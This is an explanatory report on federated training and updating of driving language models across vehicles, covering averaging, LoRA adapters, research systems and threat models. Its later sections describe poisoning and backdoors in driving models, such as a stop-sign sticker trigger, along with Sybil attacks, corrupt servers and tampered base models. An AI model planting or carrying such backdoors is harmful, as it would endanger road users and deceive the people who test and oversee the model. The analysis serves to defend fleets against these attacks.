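# Secure federated training and updating of language models across autonomous vehicles

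## What is federated training of a language model across vehicles?

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that never leaves the devices or organisations that collected it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only an update, the change in the model's numerical weights, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a new version of the model and sends it back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and gave it its standard form in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and designed it with phones in mind, because the photographs and typed messages on phones are good training material but too private to copy to a data centre. With vehicles, the client is a single car, or a manufacturer or fleet operator acting for many cars, and the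 shared model helps to drive.

### What the model does in a car

A driving language model may only read and write text, but most current designs also take in images, and some output a path for the car. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys this last group, called vision-language-action models. Their inputs are typically images from six to eight cameras, sometimes points from a laser scanner (lidar), the car's speed and steering angle, and an instruction in words, such as to turn left at the next junction. The output can be a sentence that explains the scene, a trajectory written as a list of positions the car should reach at successive moments, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake.

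In some designs one model does all of this. In others, which the survey calls dual-system, the language model reasons slowly about the scene and passes guidance to a separate planner, which chooses the path and can enforce physical and safety limits. If the language model is corrupted, this planner may reject its dangerous guidance. When the language model outputs the trajectory itself, the only protection is whatever checks the maker has added.

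The same kind of model can serve the people on board. *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (Borazjani, Nadimi and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a vision for such training, describes a driver who photographs a dashboard warning light and gets an explanation that draws on the car's diagnostics.

### Why makers might leave the data in the car

Driving data is intimate because location traces reveal where someone lives, worships and sees a doctor, and the cameras film people who never agreed to it. *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), a checklist from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, briefly sets out the duties that apply in Europe. It treats a connected car as "terminal equipment", like a phone, so reading data from it usually requires the user's prior consent. It also advises companies to process data inside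 the car wherever possible. Data that reveals an offence, such as speed combined with location, should generally not leave the car for processing. Federated training fits this advice, but it probably does not remove the need for consent, since an update is also information read from the car.

Chinese provisions in force since October 2021 also encourage companies to process data inside the vehicle unless sending it out is necessary (Future of Privacy Forum, *China's Car Privacy and Security Regulation is Effective on October 1, 2021*, 2021). Street video that shows faces or number plates counts as "important data", which must stay in China unless its export passes a security assessment. Guidelines of February 2026 keep that assessment, according to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* (2026). The law firm DLA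 Piper (2026) reports that companies must now look for important data among the algorithms, training data and feature data of automated driving. On that wording, a carmaker that trains in Shanghai and averages the updates in Stuttgart cannot assume that it may export them without an assessment.

The volume of data is also a problem. Published figures are rough. Slaughter and May, another law firm, puts a connected car at 25 gigabytes an hour, while All About Industries' *China Provides Clarity on Data Export* (2026) puts connected driving at up to 1.4 terabytes. The figures differ more than fiftyfold, so they probably count different things. Even at the lower figure, an hour of driving would take about seven hours to send at 1 megabyte per second, the upload ceiling that McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones.

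A carmaker could upload only the interesting minutes of driving, which weakens the bandwidth argument for federated training. Everyone wants to learn from those minutes, though, because driving models generalise poorly to rare scenes that are under-represented in their training data. These scenes are scattered across many cars: one car may meet an overturned trailer in fog at most once, while a large fleet meets several a year. The main attraction of federated training is that it pools what the cars learned from such scenes without pooling the footage. Systems such as the one proposed in *FLAD* (Cai and Chen, 2025) try to do this with language models.

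### One round, step by step

In a fleet where each car is a separate client, the manufacturer's server holds version t of the model. Each round, the server sends the current weights to only some of the cars, because beyond a certain number, extra clients add little. Each selected car runs the model on its stored clips, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, going over the clips one or more times.

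The right answers for training on trajectories can take almost no work to obtain if a human was driving, because the recording shows the path the driver took next. The recording has no equivalent for explanations in words, so a person or another model has to supply them.

When it has finished, the car subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended up with and sends the difference to the server. The server averages the differences that arrive and adds the result to version t. The outcome is version t+1, and once the server sends it to the cars it is a release. One such cycle is a round. The averaging rule is:

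w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ (n_i / n) Δ_i

Here w(t) is the list of all the model's weights at the start of round t, and w(t+1) is the list after it. Δ_i is the update from client i, a list of the same length. Client i trained on n_i examples, all clients in the round trained on n examples in total, and Σ is the sum over those clients. An update from a client with twice the data therefore counts twice as much. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the clients' complete models, which is equivalent because every client starts from w(t) and the fractions n_i / n add up to one.

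Suppose three cars have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples, and one of the model's weights is currently 0.500. The cars send changes to that weight of +0.020, −0.010 and +0.005. Multiplied by each car's share of the 10,000 examples (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), the changes become +0.002, −0.003 and +0.003. They add up to +0.002, so the new value is 0.502.

The formula does not limit the size of Δ_i. If the first car sends +2.000 instead of +0.020, the weight becomes 0.700, even though that car holds only a tenth of the data. Each client also reports its own count n_i, which the server cannot check directly because it never sees the data.

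### Making the update small enough to send

A language model can have billions of weights, too many for most cars to retrain in full or to upload every round. The usual remedy is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* for language models in general, with no thought of vehicles. A model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W0, as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

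W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the engineers choose before training. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and training begins from the original model. Together, A and B form the LoRA adapter.

A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16,777,216 weights. With rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. A model with 32 layers and four such matrices in each has 128 of them. At two bytes a weight, full updates to all 128 would come to about 4.3 gigabytes, and the adapters to about 34 megabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, the full updates would take 72 minutes to send and the adapters 34 seconds. The reduction can be larger. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes,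 using rank 4 on only some of the matrices.

Training an adapter takes much less memory than training every weight, but the car must still hold and run the whole model while it trains. After training, the car can add BA to W0 so that the model runs as fast as it did without the adapter, and it can later subtract BA to get W0 back. In federated training with LoRA, the cars send changes to A and B, but averaging the As and the Bs separately does not give the average of the products BA.

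### What sets cars apart from phones and hospitals

McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. An electric car charging overnight is in a similar position, but a moving car needs its computing power for driving and passes from one base station to the next, so the set of cars in a round keeps changing. *Fed-DLoRA* (2026) models training around a single base station and allows for cars that fail to take part even while inside the coverage area. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car crosses a cell one kilometre wide in 36 seconds, barely enough time for the 34-megabyte upload above.

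Updates therefore arrive late. A server can wait for the slowest car, which holds up everyone, or it can work asynchronously and take in updates as they come. *AlignFed* (Wang, Gao and Wang, 2026), a study of language models on mixed edge devices rather than vehicles in particular, has each client tag its update with the model version it started from. The update's lateness is the current version number minus the tag. If a car downloads version 40 and next finds a good connection when the server has reached version 46, its update is six versions late. Because the update was computed from version 40, adding it to version 46 may move the model in a wrong direction. Cars with fast computers and good reception also report more often, so data from their roads will come to dominate the average unless the server corrects for this.

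Cars also carry different sensors. Some have lidar and others have only cameras, and a car can't train the part of a model that processes data from a sensor it doesn't have.

The data also differ from car to car, and not at random. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are, in effect, random draws from the same pool. Data from cars are non-IID. A car in Detroit records snow and a car in Phoenix records glare and dust, so an update trained on either car's data may not suit the whole fleet. The correct action can also depend on location. A driver in Phoenix may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City the same turn is normally illegal. The data also change with the seasons and with roadworks. For security, this variation in the data is perhaps the most troublesome of the differences, because an honest update can look like an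 attack if it comes from an unusual place or is six versions late.

Federated learning is also common among hospitals, which are few, know each other's identities, and keep their servers in locked rooms. Cars spend years on the street, and owners, renters, mechanics and thieves can all get physical access to the computers inside. Phone owners have the same access to their phones, but a corrupted keyboard model suggests a wrong word, while a corrupted driving model may suggest a path that hits a pedestrian. The EDPB checklist warns that infotainment systems can be highly vulnerable to hackers and tells manufacturers to separate a car's critical safety functions from its telecommunications. Federated training of a driving model requires a controlled exception to that separation, because updates received over the mobile link change how the car drives.

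### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting training on purpose. In data poisoning the attacker supplies false examples, and in model poisoning the attacker manipulates the update itself, as with the +2.000 above. An attacker could poison the data by altering the clips stored in a few hundred cars so that the recorded "correct" response to a person stepping onto a crossing is to keep going. The cars would train as usual and send their updates, and if the server averaged them in, every car in the fleet might brake a little later. Each altered car is a malicious client, although its owner may not know about the attack. A car with a misaligned camera can also send a harmful update without an attacker being involved.

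A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A model with a backdoor might stop correctly at every stop sign except those with a small yellow sticker, where it proposes a trajectory straight across the junction. The trigger could also be a phrase in a passenger's request. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor. Backdoors are much harder to notice than general damage because the model performs well in test drives that don't include the trigger.

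### The way up and the way down

Cars and the server send data to each other, and each direction needs its own protection. Many cars send updates, some possibly malicious, to a server that cannot see the data behind them. Encryption and digital signatures can establish which car sent an update and that nobody altered it in transit, but not whether someone tampered with the training itself. The server therefore has to judge the update's content by other means or limit how much any one car can change the model.

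One server sends the new model to every car, so an attacker who can forge a release or take over the server can reach the whole fleet at once without poisoning any training updates. Signatures are the main defense, since a car can refuse any model that lacks the maker's signature. They do not help if a car sent the server a poisoned update, because the server averages that update into the new version, the maker signs it, and each car finds the signature valid and installs the model.

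## Has anyone trained driving language models this way?

Researchers have only partly done this. A team at NVIDIA has used federated training on a ten-billion-parameter driving language model, but on data-centre hardware, with each client representing a whole region or type of vehicle. Other groups have run federated training on the kind of small computer a car might carry, but for other kinds of driving networks. We found no public account of cars on the road training a language model together. Borazjani and colleagues, who argue for the idea, call it "largely underexplored".

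### Cars that train only the vision encoder

FLAD, designed by Xiang, Zhi and colleagues, comes closest to a complete system for vehicles. It divides the work among the cars, edge servers near the road and a central cloud. Each car trains a vision encoder, a network that turns camera images and lidar points into a compact set of numbers called features. Each edge server averages the encoders from nearby cars, the cloud averages the results from the edge servers, and every car receives the new encoder.

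The language model, a LLaMA-7B, runs on the edge server. The cloud first trains it on public driving data, and the edge server then fine-tunes it with LoRA on features that the cars send. On the road, a car sends its features to the edge server and gets back a list of positions to drive to, which a simple onboard controller turns into steering and throttle. So only the encoder's training is federated, and the cars don't send updates for the language model. A malicious car could probably still corrupt the language model by sending false features during fine-tuning.

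FLAD's results come from two separate set-ups. Xiang and colleagues measured speed, memory and recovery from failures on a hardware prototype made of seven NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers built for robots and similar machines. Four were Nanos and two were NXs, each with 8 gigabytes of memory, and one was an AGX with 32. The team measured driving quality in CARLA, a driving simulator, running on servers with data-centre GPUs. The simulation had 50 virtual vehicles, 5 of which took part in each round.

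In the simulation, the encoder's accuracy at predicting traffic lights rose from 79.9% to 92.66%. The starting figure is for an encoder that Xiang and colleagues had already trained centrally, and they credit the gain to further training on data from particular towns. The comparison shows that local data helped, but it doesn't show whether federated training beats central training on the same data. With the new encoders, simulated cars completed 15% more of their routes, although the choice of language model mattered more.

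The absolute scores were low. The best combination had a route completion of 30.8 and an infraction score of 0.38, where 1 means no infractions. Xiang and colleagues define the driving score as the product of these two, which is about 12, but they report 30. Averaging over routes can produce a gap, but hardly one this large, so the driving scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

Many cars lack the memory to train even the encoder, so FLAD splits it into consecutive pieces across a group of neighbouring cars. The first car runs its piece on its own recordings and sends the intermediate results by radio to the next, and the corrections travel back along the same chain. The cars take turns going first so that training uses data from all of them. In a test with two boards, each piece involved about 2.4 gigabytes of traffic in under 15 minutes.

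A malicious car in the middle of this chain can also distort the pieces that honest cars are training, by altering the results it passes forward or the corrections it passes back. The server treats the whole group as one client, which makes the culprit hard to find. Xiang and colleagues tested their system with cars dropping out, but not with an attacker. After a dropout, it recovered in 5 seconds, compared with 50 for a full relaunch.

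### Federated training of a full driving model

The strongest evidence that federated training works on a driving language model comes from *DeltaForge* (Wang, Poorsartep and Esfandiari, 2026), which proposes a way to merge finished models and uses federated training as a baseline. The paper starts from Alpamayo 1.5, an openly released vision-language-action model from NVIDIA with about 8 billion parameters for vision and reasoning and 2 billion for producing the trajectory. The model can also answer questions about a road scene, a use that *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines.

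They measure the error as minADE, the minimum average displacement error. The model proposes six trajectories for the same scene. For each one, the researchers take the distance between the predicted and the true position at successive moments over five seconds, and average these distances. They keep the smallest of the six averages:

minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σ ‖p_k(t) − q(t)‖

Here p_k(t) is the position at moment t on the k-th proposed trajectory, q(t) is the position the vehicle actually reached, and T is the number of moments. The measure is generous because it counts only the closest trajectory, while a car on the road has to pick one of the six without knowing which is best. If five trajectories miss by 4 metres and the sixth by 1, the error is 1 metre.

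The test covers six domains that differ in country, terrain and vehicle. All errors are in metres, and lower is better:

| Domain | Federated | Pooled data | Separate experts | DeltaForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and European cars (base model's own data) | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.957 | 0.919 |
| Urban China | 1.224 | 1.246 | 1.035 | 1.019 |
| Urban Japan | 1.717 | 1.770 | 1.683 | 1.715 |
| Off-road, all-terrain vehicle | 1.346 | 1.309 | 1.229 | 1.205 |
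| Off-road, car | 0.699 | 0.921 | 0.514 | 0.695 |
| European highway, truck | 0.859 | 0.622 | 0.460 | 0.542 |
| Mean | 1.109 | 1.113 | 0.980 | 1.016 |

The mean error was 2.965 metres without any fine-tuning. Federated training removed most of it and did as well on average as pooling all the data. The two methods differed a lot by vehicle type, however, with federated training 0.22 metres better for off-road cars and 0.24 metres worse for trucks. A separate expert for each domain had a lower average error than either, probably because a single set of weights is a compromise between driving a truck on a motorway and a buggy on a forest trail.

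These results do not carry over directly to a fleet in which each car is a client. Each client here represents a driving domain with between about 17,000 and 35,000 training samples, and a single car would hold far fewer. Wang, Poorsartep and Esfandiari trained each domain expert on eight H100 data-centre GPUs and updated all the weights, whereas a car would more likely train a LoRA adapter. Their experiments also did not include clients losing their connection partway through a round, as a car could when it moves out of range.

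The test is also open-loop. It compares the model's predictions with recordings, so the model's mistakes don't affect what it sees next. In real driving, a car that drifts 20 centimetres sees a slightly unfamiliar scene and may drift further. Lian and López (2026), in *FedE2E*, make this objection to most earlier federated work on end-to-end driving, in which a single network maps sensor data to driving commands. They tested their own system closed-loop in the CARLA simulator, where the network's decisions move the car, and used different maps from those in training.

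### Merging finished models

DeltaForge itself does not require training rounds. Each operator fine-tunes its own copy of Alpamayo and hands over the finished weights once, along with about 200 sample clips. This suits companies that are willing to share a model but not to synchronize their training with competitors.

The merging starts with subtraction. For each large weight matrix, the difference between operator i's version and the original W0 is Δ_i, which is the same quantity as an update in federated learning. The method then searches all the differences together for the directions they have in common and stores these in two shared matrices, U and V. Each operator's contribution shrinks to a small matrix C_i, 256 by 256, that records how much of each shared direction it uses. For each driving clip, the merged model uses the weights

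W = W0 + U (Σ w_i C_i) Vᵀ

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. The shares w_i come from a router, a small network that looks at the camera image and the vehicle's recent motion and decides whose contribution fits. A newcomer adds only 42 million parameters, about 0.3% of the base model. The merged model also kept its ability to answer questions about driving, with 73.8% on a standard test against 73.2% for the original.

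This system still accepts weights from outsiders. A malicious operator, or an attacker who has broken into an operator's training computers, can submit a Δ_i that contains a backdoor. The risk is in some ways greater than with averaging, because honest updates dilute a poisoned one there, whereas the router may give a clip almost entirely to one contributor. When Wang, Poorsartep and Esfandiari tried the merged model on American trucks it had never trained on, the router sent 90% of the clips to the expert trained on European trucks. The error fell from 8.99 to 1.06 metres, but whoever supplied the European weights would largely control how the American trucks drive.

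Compressing a contribution into 256 shared directions discards part of it, which might happen to include a backdoor. But an attacker among the first contributors helps determine those directions. The paper includes no security test, so merged models need at least the same checks on contributors and their weights as federated ones.

FedE2E also collects finished models, in this case from organisations, and uses them as teachers for a new one. After a single upload from each client, the new model reached a driving score of 55.85 and successfully completed 24.7% of its test routes. Five rounds of communication raised the score to 60.35, though that gain may not be enough to persuade a company that would rather share once.

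### Vehicle projects without a trained language model

Most federated work with automotive partners concerns perception. Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, has worked on it for several years with the research institute RISE, the national centre AI Sweden and Volvo Cars. RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* introduces their study of how cars can train an object detector together without sending images to a data centre, and how to transfer what they learned to the next generation of cars.

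AI Sweden's earlier study, *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*, addressed the missing labels and found promise in letting the car generate its own labels or in training with few or none. The follow-up project, AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning*, is the closest of these efforts to real driving because it uses the development fleet of Zenseact and Volvo Cars, although those cars belong to engineers rather than customers. Funding is also on a research scale. RISE's *DART*, a current project with Zenseact and the team behind NVIDIA's federated-learning software FLARE, has 12 months and 1 million Swedish kronor, which might pay for one researcher.

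*iFLOW*, a collaboration between the University of Delaware and Toyota's North American research arm, uses a language model to schedule training but does not train the language model itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues connected three Jetson Orin NX boards over wi-fi and used them to train three small networks: one predicts the driver's next manoeuvre, one detects pedestrians and vehicles, and one finds lane markings. After each turn, Llama 3.3 70B, running on a workstation, used a report on each board's load, memory and results to choose which network that board should train next.

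The system cut waiting time. On one board, the manoeuvre network reached its target in 148 seconds, compared with 212 and 288 seconds under two earlier scheduling methods. But all three boards trained each network on the same dataset, so the experiment left out the differences between cars that make federated training hard. *FedWM-Guard* (2026) concerns another kind of network, the world model, which predicts how a traffic scene will change.

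### Language models without vehicles

The training method works on small vision-language models. *FedVLM* (Mitra, Anjum and colleagues, 2025) mentions driving as a motivation, but its experiments used general images and questions, with two to eight simulated clients on a single workstation GPU. The team fine-tuned Florence-2, which has fewer than a billion parameters, with LoRA adapters in the last layer only. Each client kept its A matrix local and sent its B matrix to the server for averaging. With four clients holding different kinds of images, accuracy averaged 86.7%, compared with 69.6% when clients shared both matrices.

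However, if every car in a fleet keeps a private A, no two cars run the same model, and the manufacturer cannot test the exact model a car uses unless that car also sends its A.

Robotics is somewhat further along with models that output actions. *Co-VLA* (2026) describes federated training for robots' vision-language-action models and still calls the field underexplored. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers open software for such experiments. It treats as an open question whether a large model can adapt across many sites this way without losing what it learned before. The robots work from fixed sites, so these projects don't have to handle clients that drive out of range.

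### What manufacturers have announced

Carmakers' suppliers are putting language models into cars. The engineering company FEV, for example, is building small ones with Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to Business Motoring's *Microsoft, NVIDIA and FEV partner on in-car generative AI*. They are meant to run without an internet connection, control functions such as the dashboard, and back up a larger model in the cloud. The announcement also covers automated driving, but it does not mention training in the car or federated learning.

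We found no manufacturer that uses federated training for a language model in production. This is weak evidence that none does, since companies may have little reason to publish how they train their models.

### What a car's computer could train

Running a driving language model already strains good hardware. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports about 250 milliseconds per decision on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, for models whose language part has 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 3.5 metres in that time. Training the model as well would have to wait until the car is parked.

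A vehicle's memory limits the size of the model it can train. Xiang and colleagues note that a vehicle may have less than 12 gigabytes available, and that training every weight usually takes about ten times the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a language model with half a billion parameters occupies 1 gigabyte and would need about 10 to train, which just fits. Alpamayo 1.5, with 11 billion parameters by the DeltaForge count, occupies 22 gigabytes and would need more than 220. Training it with LoRA would take only the 22 gigabytes plus some working memory.

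Some experimental vehicles have that much. The small prototype in *AdaptAV* (2026) carries a Jetson AGX Orin with 64 gigabytes of memory, but its developers still retrained its vision model on an A100 in the cloud. Researchers training driving language models also tend to use far larger machines. *GraphPilot* (2025) reports that several of these models were trained on eight L40 data-centre GPUs, including some that used LoRA.

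A rough calculation suggests that speed is a smaller obstacle than memory. Alpamayo needs about 21 billion operations to process one token, the unit of text or image that a language model handles, and training a LoRA adapter takes perhaps twice as many. If a clip comes to 1,000 tokens, training on it takes 42 trillion operations. The AGX board in the FLAD testbed can do 3.85 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, one clip would take about 22 seconds, and a car could process about 1,300 clips during eight hours in a garage. The Chinese city dataset in the DeltaForge comparison has nearly 25,000 samples, so a single pass through it would take one such car about 19 nights, or 19 cars one night.

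A well-equipped car could therefore conceivably train an adapter overnight, and more easily with a model under a billion parameters. But Jetson boards are development hardware, and a production car may have less memory to spare. For a model as large as Alpamayo, the practical client today is an operator or manufacturer with its own GPUs. Such a client must first collect recordings from its cars, which gives up part of the privacy that motivated federated training, and it then sends a single update based on data from thousands of vehicles.

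## Who could tamper with the training, and can vehicles prove they are sound?

An attacker can tamper with the training from inside a car, from the road in front of it, at an edge node or the server, or in the base model before any car starts training. The attacker's position determines what they can change and how much of the model and data they can see.

| Attacker | Controls | Sees |
|---|---|---|
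| Owner altering their own car | That car's recordings, and its update after breaking into the computer | That car's data and the model sent to it |
| Remote intruder | The same, in every car the intrusion reaches | The same, for all those cars |
| Someone staging false scenes | What the sensors of passing cars pick up | Only how the cars behave |
| Sybil attacker with many fake identities | The updates and example counts of clients that don't exist as cars | The model, whenever the server picks a fake client |
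| Corrupt edge node | Updates from its area and the model it passes back | Each update from its area, unless encryption hides it |
| Corrupt server | The averaging and every new version | All updates, with the same exception |
| Supplier of a tampered base model | The weights from which training starts | Nothing of the fleet |

An attacker who can change only the recordings is more limited than one who can also change the update. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) studied large federated systems such as phone keyboards. They point out that an unaltered training program can turn false data only into updates that some data could produce, while an attacker who writes the update directly can choose any numbers. Fewer attackers can do this because it requires breaking into the device.

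They also assume that an attacker who hasn't broken in learns nothing about the model in training, because phones make predictions with one model and train another. This assumption is weaker for cars. If the release that drives the car is also the starting point for the next round of training, an owner who extracts it has a recent copy of the model the other cars are training.

An attacker who stages scenes has the least access, and is limited further because the driving labels come from recordings of human drivers. If the attacker puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign, drivers still stop, so the model learns the right response. A staged scene does harm only if it changes what drivers do, as counterfeit lane markings might, or if it causes errors in the explanations that another model writes.

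Attackers could also corrupt training data by radio. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026), which proposes a security architecture but reports no experiments, describes attackers who send counterfeit satellite signals so that a car miscalculates its position. If the car recorded its path from satellite positions alone, the trajectory labeled "correct" would be wrong even though the driver drove well. Comparing the satellite positions with data from the cameras and wheel sensors should expose most such errors.

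In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins under many identities. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), a survey, cites an early experiment in which two fake clients were enough to make a shared model classify handwritten 1s as 7s. Fake clients are easy to create where anyone can join, since one machine can emulate many phones. A fleet is harder to enter because every client needs credentials from the maker. According to Medam, who writes about messages between cars, attackers get around this by cloning real credentials or by using withdrawn ones before news of the withdrawal has spread.

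A corrupt server can attack the training without poisoned updates. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) describes a server that leaves out chosen participants' updates, or sends different models to different participants to find out about their private data. An edge node can do the same to the cars in its area. In FLAD, the edge server also runs the language model, so a corrupt one could replace that model.

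An attacker who tampers with the base model can plant a backdoor before the first training round. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights W0 unchanged, so a backdoor in W0 remains unless the adapter happens to counteract it. The backdoor would reach the whole fleet even if no one tampered with the training on any car.

### How often malicious cars fill a round

A server that picks cars at random will sometimes pick a bad set. Suppose it draws 10 cars per round from a large fleet in which a share p is malicious. The number of malicious cars in the round, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

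P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) p^k (1 − p)^(10−k), for k from 5 to 10

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k cars out of 10. The usual threshold for danger is half because most robust aggregation rules need an honest majority. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), a theoretical paper, makes the more general point that engineers set such a rule to tolerate a certain number of malicious clients, and that malicious clients can control the result of any round that includes more than that number.

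If 10% of the fleet is malicious, the chance of five or more malicious cars in a round is 0.16%. Over 100 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)^100, or about 15%, by the formula that *FedVal* (2023) uses for repeated rounds. If 30% of the fleet is malicious, the chance is 15% in a single round and about 80% within ten. If 1% is malicious, the chance is roughly one in 400,000 over 100 rounds.

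Drawing more cars per round helps as long as most of the fleet is honest. If 30% of the fleet is malicious, the chance that at least half the cars in a round are malicious falls from 15% with 10 cars to about 1 in 45,000 with 100.

Under plain averaging, a single malicious car can skew the model because its update can be any size. If one car in 10,000 is malicious, a round of 10 cars has a 0.1% chance of including one. Over 100 rounds, the chance rises to nearly 10%.

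### One flaw, many cars

The formula holds if the server draws vehicles evenly from the whole fleet and the share of malicious vehicles stays fixed. Neither is safe to assume, because cars of the same model run the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one can often use it on all of them.

Suppose one model line makes up 30% of the fleet, and there is a one-in-three chance that someone exploits a flaw in it. The expected malicious share is still 10%. But the chance that malicious cars make up at least half of a ten-car round is a third of 15%, or 5%, which is thirty times the earlier figure. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is about one in three, because it is almost certain to happen once the attacker controls the cars. If the flaw affects more than half the fleet, drawing more cars per round makes such a round more likely.

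Choosing which vehicles train can concentrate the risk further. If only the newest vehicle line has enough memory to train, every vehicle in a round may run identical software, even though that line is a small part of the fleet.

In several recent cases, a single flaw led to much wider access, although none involved training. IT-Online's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes an audit by the security company Kaspersky that started from a flaw in a contractor's public wiki. The flaw gave researchers a list of users and scrambled passwords, some weak enough to guess. These led them to the contractor's issue tracker and from there, with the help of a misconfigured firewall, to the servers that communicate with every connected car of one manufacturer. The researchers could upload modified firmware to the cars' communication units and, through these, reach the engine and transmission. An attacker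 with that much access might also be able to alter a car's training data or its updates.

Other flaws expose just as many cars but give attackers less control. Two researchers took over customer accounts at two carmakers because the login servers still had the default password "admin", according to Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default “admin” password*. They could track, unlock and start the cars, as the owner's app can, but nothing in the report suggests they could change the cars' software.

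A single flaw can also affect several brands. Popular Science's *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* describes an anti-theft device that dealers fitted to Hondas, Toyotas, Fords and others, and that let attackers unlock the doors or keep the car from starting. Its maker reportedly learned of the flaw in January 2025 and released a fix in July 2026. The two carmakers with the default password fixed theirs about two hours after the report, because a server is quick to repair. Many training rounds could run while a flaw remains in the cars for eighteen months.

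Shared code makes such overlaps more likely. TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir* reports on researchers in Gothenburg who scanned 20 open-source projects that carmakers use in their software or to develop it. They found 827 vulnerable libraries, some of them shared by several projects. They stress that not every known flaw allows a remote attack.

### How many malicious cars should a maker expect?

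Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers were preparing for attackers who don't exist. Many papers assume an attacker controls 25% or even 50% of the clients. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Attackers would have to buy devices at about $25 each, or rent or build a large network of hijacked phones, and keep the operation hidden while their engineers adapt the attack to each change in the training software. Anyone with that much access could earn more from stolen passwords or ransomware.

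One estimate of the realistic ceiling is 0.1% of clients for attackers who falsify data and 0.01% for those who manipulate updates. In a fleet of a million cars, that is 1,000 cars and 100 cars, respectively. At those rates, malicious cars would almost never make up half the participants in a training round.

The argument is a good corrective, but its limits matter for cars. It covers only attacks that lower a model's general accuracy, not backdoors, and it assumes protection against Sybil attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider manipulated updates unlikely when the clients are a few organisations working under contract with professionally maintained software. That would describe manufacturers and fleet operators, but Kaspersky's auditors got in through a manufacturer's contractor.

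In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) distinguish attackers who take over real clients, usually less than 1% of the total, from attackers who create fake clients, which can exceed 10% where a system is easy to join. They also describe an attacker between these two, who hijacks a few real devices and uses their data to make many fake clients more convincing. They expect this mixed attack among networked cameras and routers, which attackers can already rent in bulk.

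Other papers challenge the assumptions that a few malicious clients can do little harm and that attackers will control only a few. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed to work within the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues set. *XFED* (2026) argues that malware spreading silently could plausibly take over a significant share of real clients.

Assuming a low ceiling on the share of malicious cars is probably safe most of the time, but the share would stay near zero for years and then jump to a large fraction of a model line in a week. A defence that copes with an average of 0.1% may be useless during that week.

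An intruder who can push firmware to every car might not bother to poison the training. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an insider who can control that many clients could probably control the server too. Poisoning would still appeal to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because the maker itself signs and distributes the poisoned model.

### Signed updates and changing names

Identity is the easiest thing for a car to prove. Vehicles that exchange safety messages already have a system for this, the Security Credential Management System used in North America. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) lists the authorities that share the work. One admits a vehicle to the system, another handles its requests, and a third issues the short-lived certificates the vehicle uses to sign messages. A carmaker could build a similar system for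 updates.

A signature shows which car sent an update, but not whether the update is honest or when the car made it. An attacker could record a valid update and send it again months later. To prevent this, the server issues a fresh random number, called a challenge, in every round, and the car signs the update together with that number. Poor reception complicates this because the server has to keep old challenges open for late updates. The signature should also cover the model version the car started from. Otherwise, someone who intercepts a stale update could pass it off as new.

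Cars in vehicle networks switch between pseudonym certificates that outsiders cannot link to one another. If a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could trace its journeys. In *FedTrident* (2026), which trains a model to classify road conditions from images, the pseudonym certificates last from minutes to hours.

A reputation system scores each client's past updates and trusts or excludes the client accordingly, so the server must recognise a client when it returns. If an excluded car can change its name, it could return with a clean record. A car with several valid certificates might even use them to send several updates in the same round, which would be a Sybil attack with genuine credentials.

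*CATS* (2025), designed for cars that share sensor data rather than train models, offers a way around this. Each car has a permanent certificate, which it uses only with a central authority, and pseudonyms that last up to 24 hours. The authority writes the car's trust status into each pseudonym. When the status changes, the authority revokes the old pseudonyms and issues new ones. Other cars learn whether to trust a sender without learning who it is, but the authority must be able to link every pseudonym to a car.

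A manufacturer that collects updates directly from its own cars could avoid the problem by using each car's permanent identity, which it already knows. Pseudonyms matter more when roadside nodes or several companies handle the updates. A permanent identity does, however, let the server gather everything one car's updates reveal over the years.

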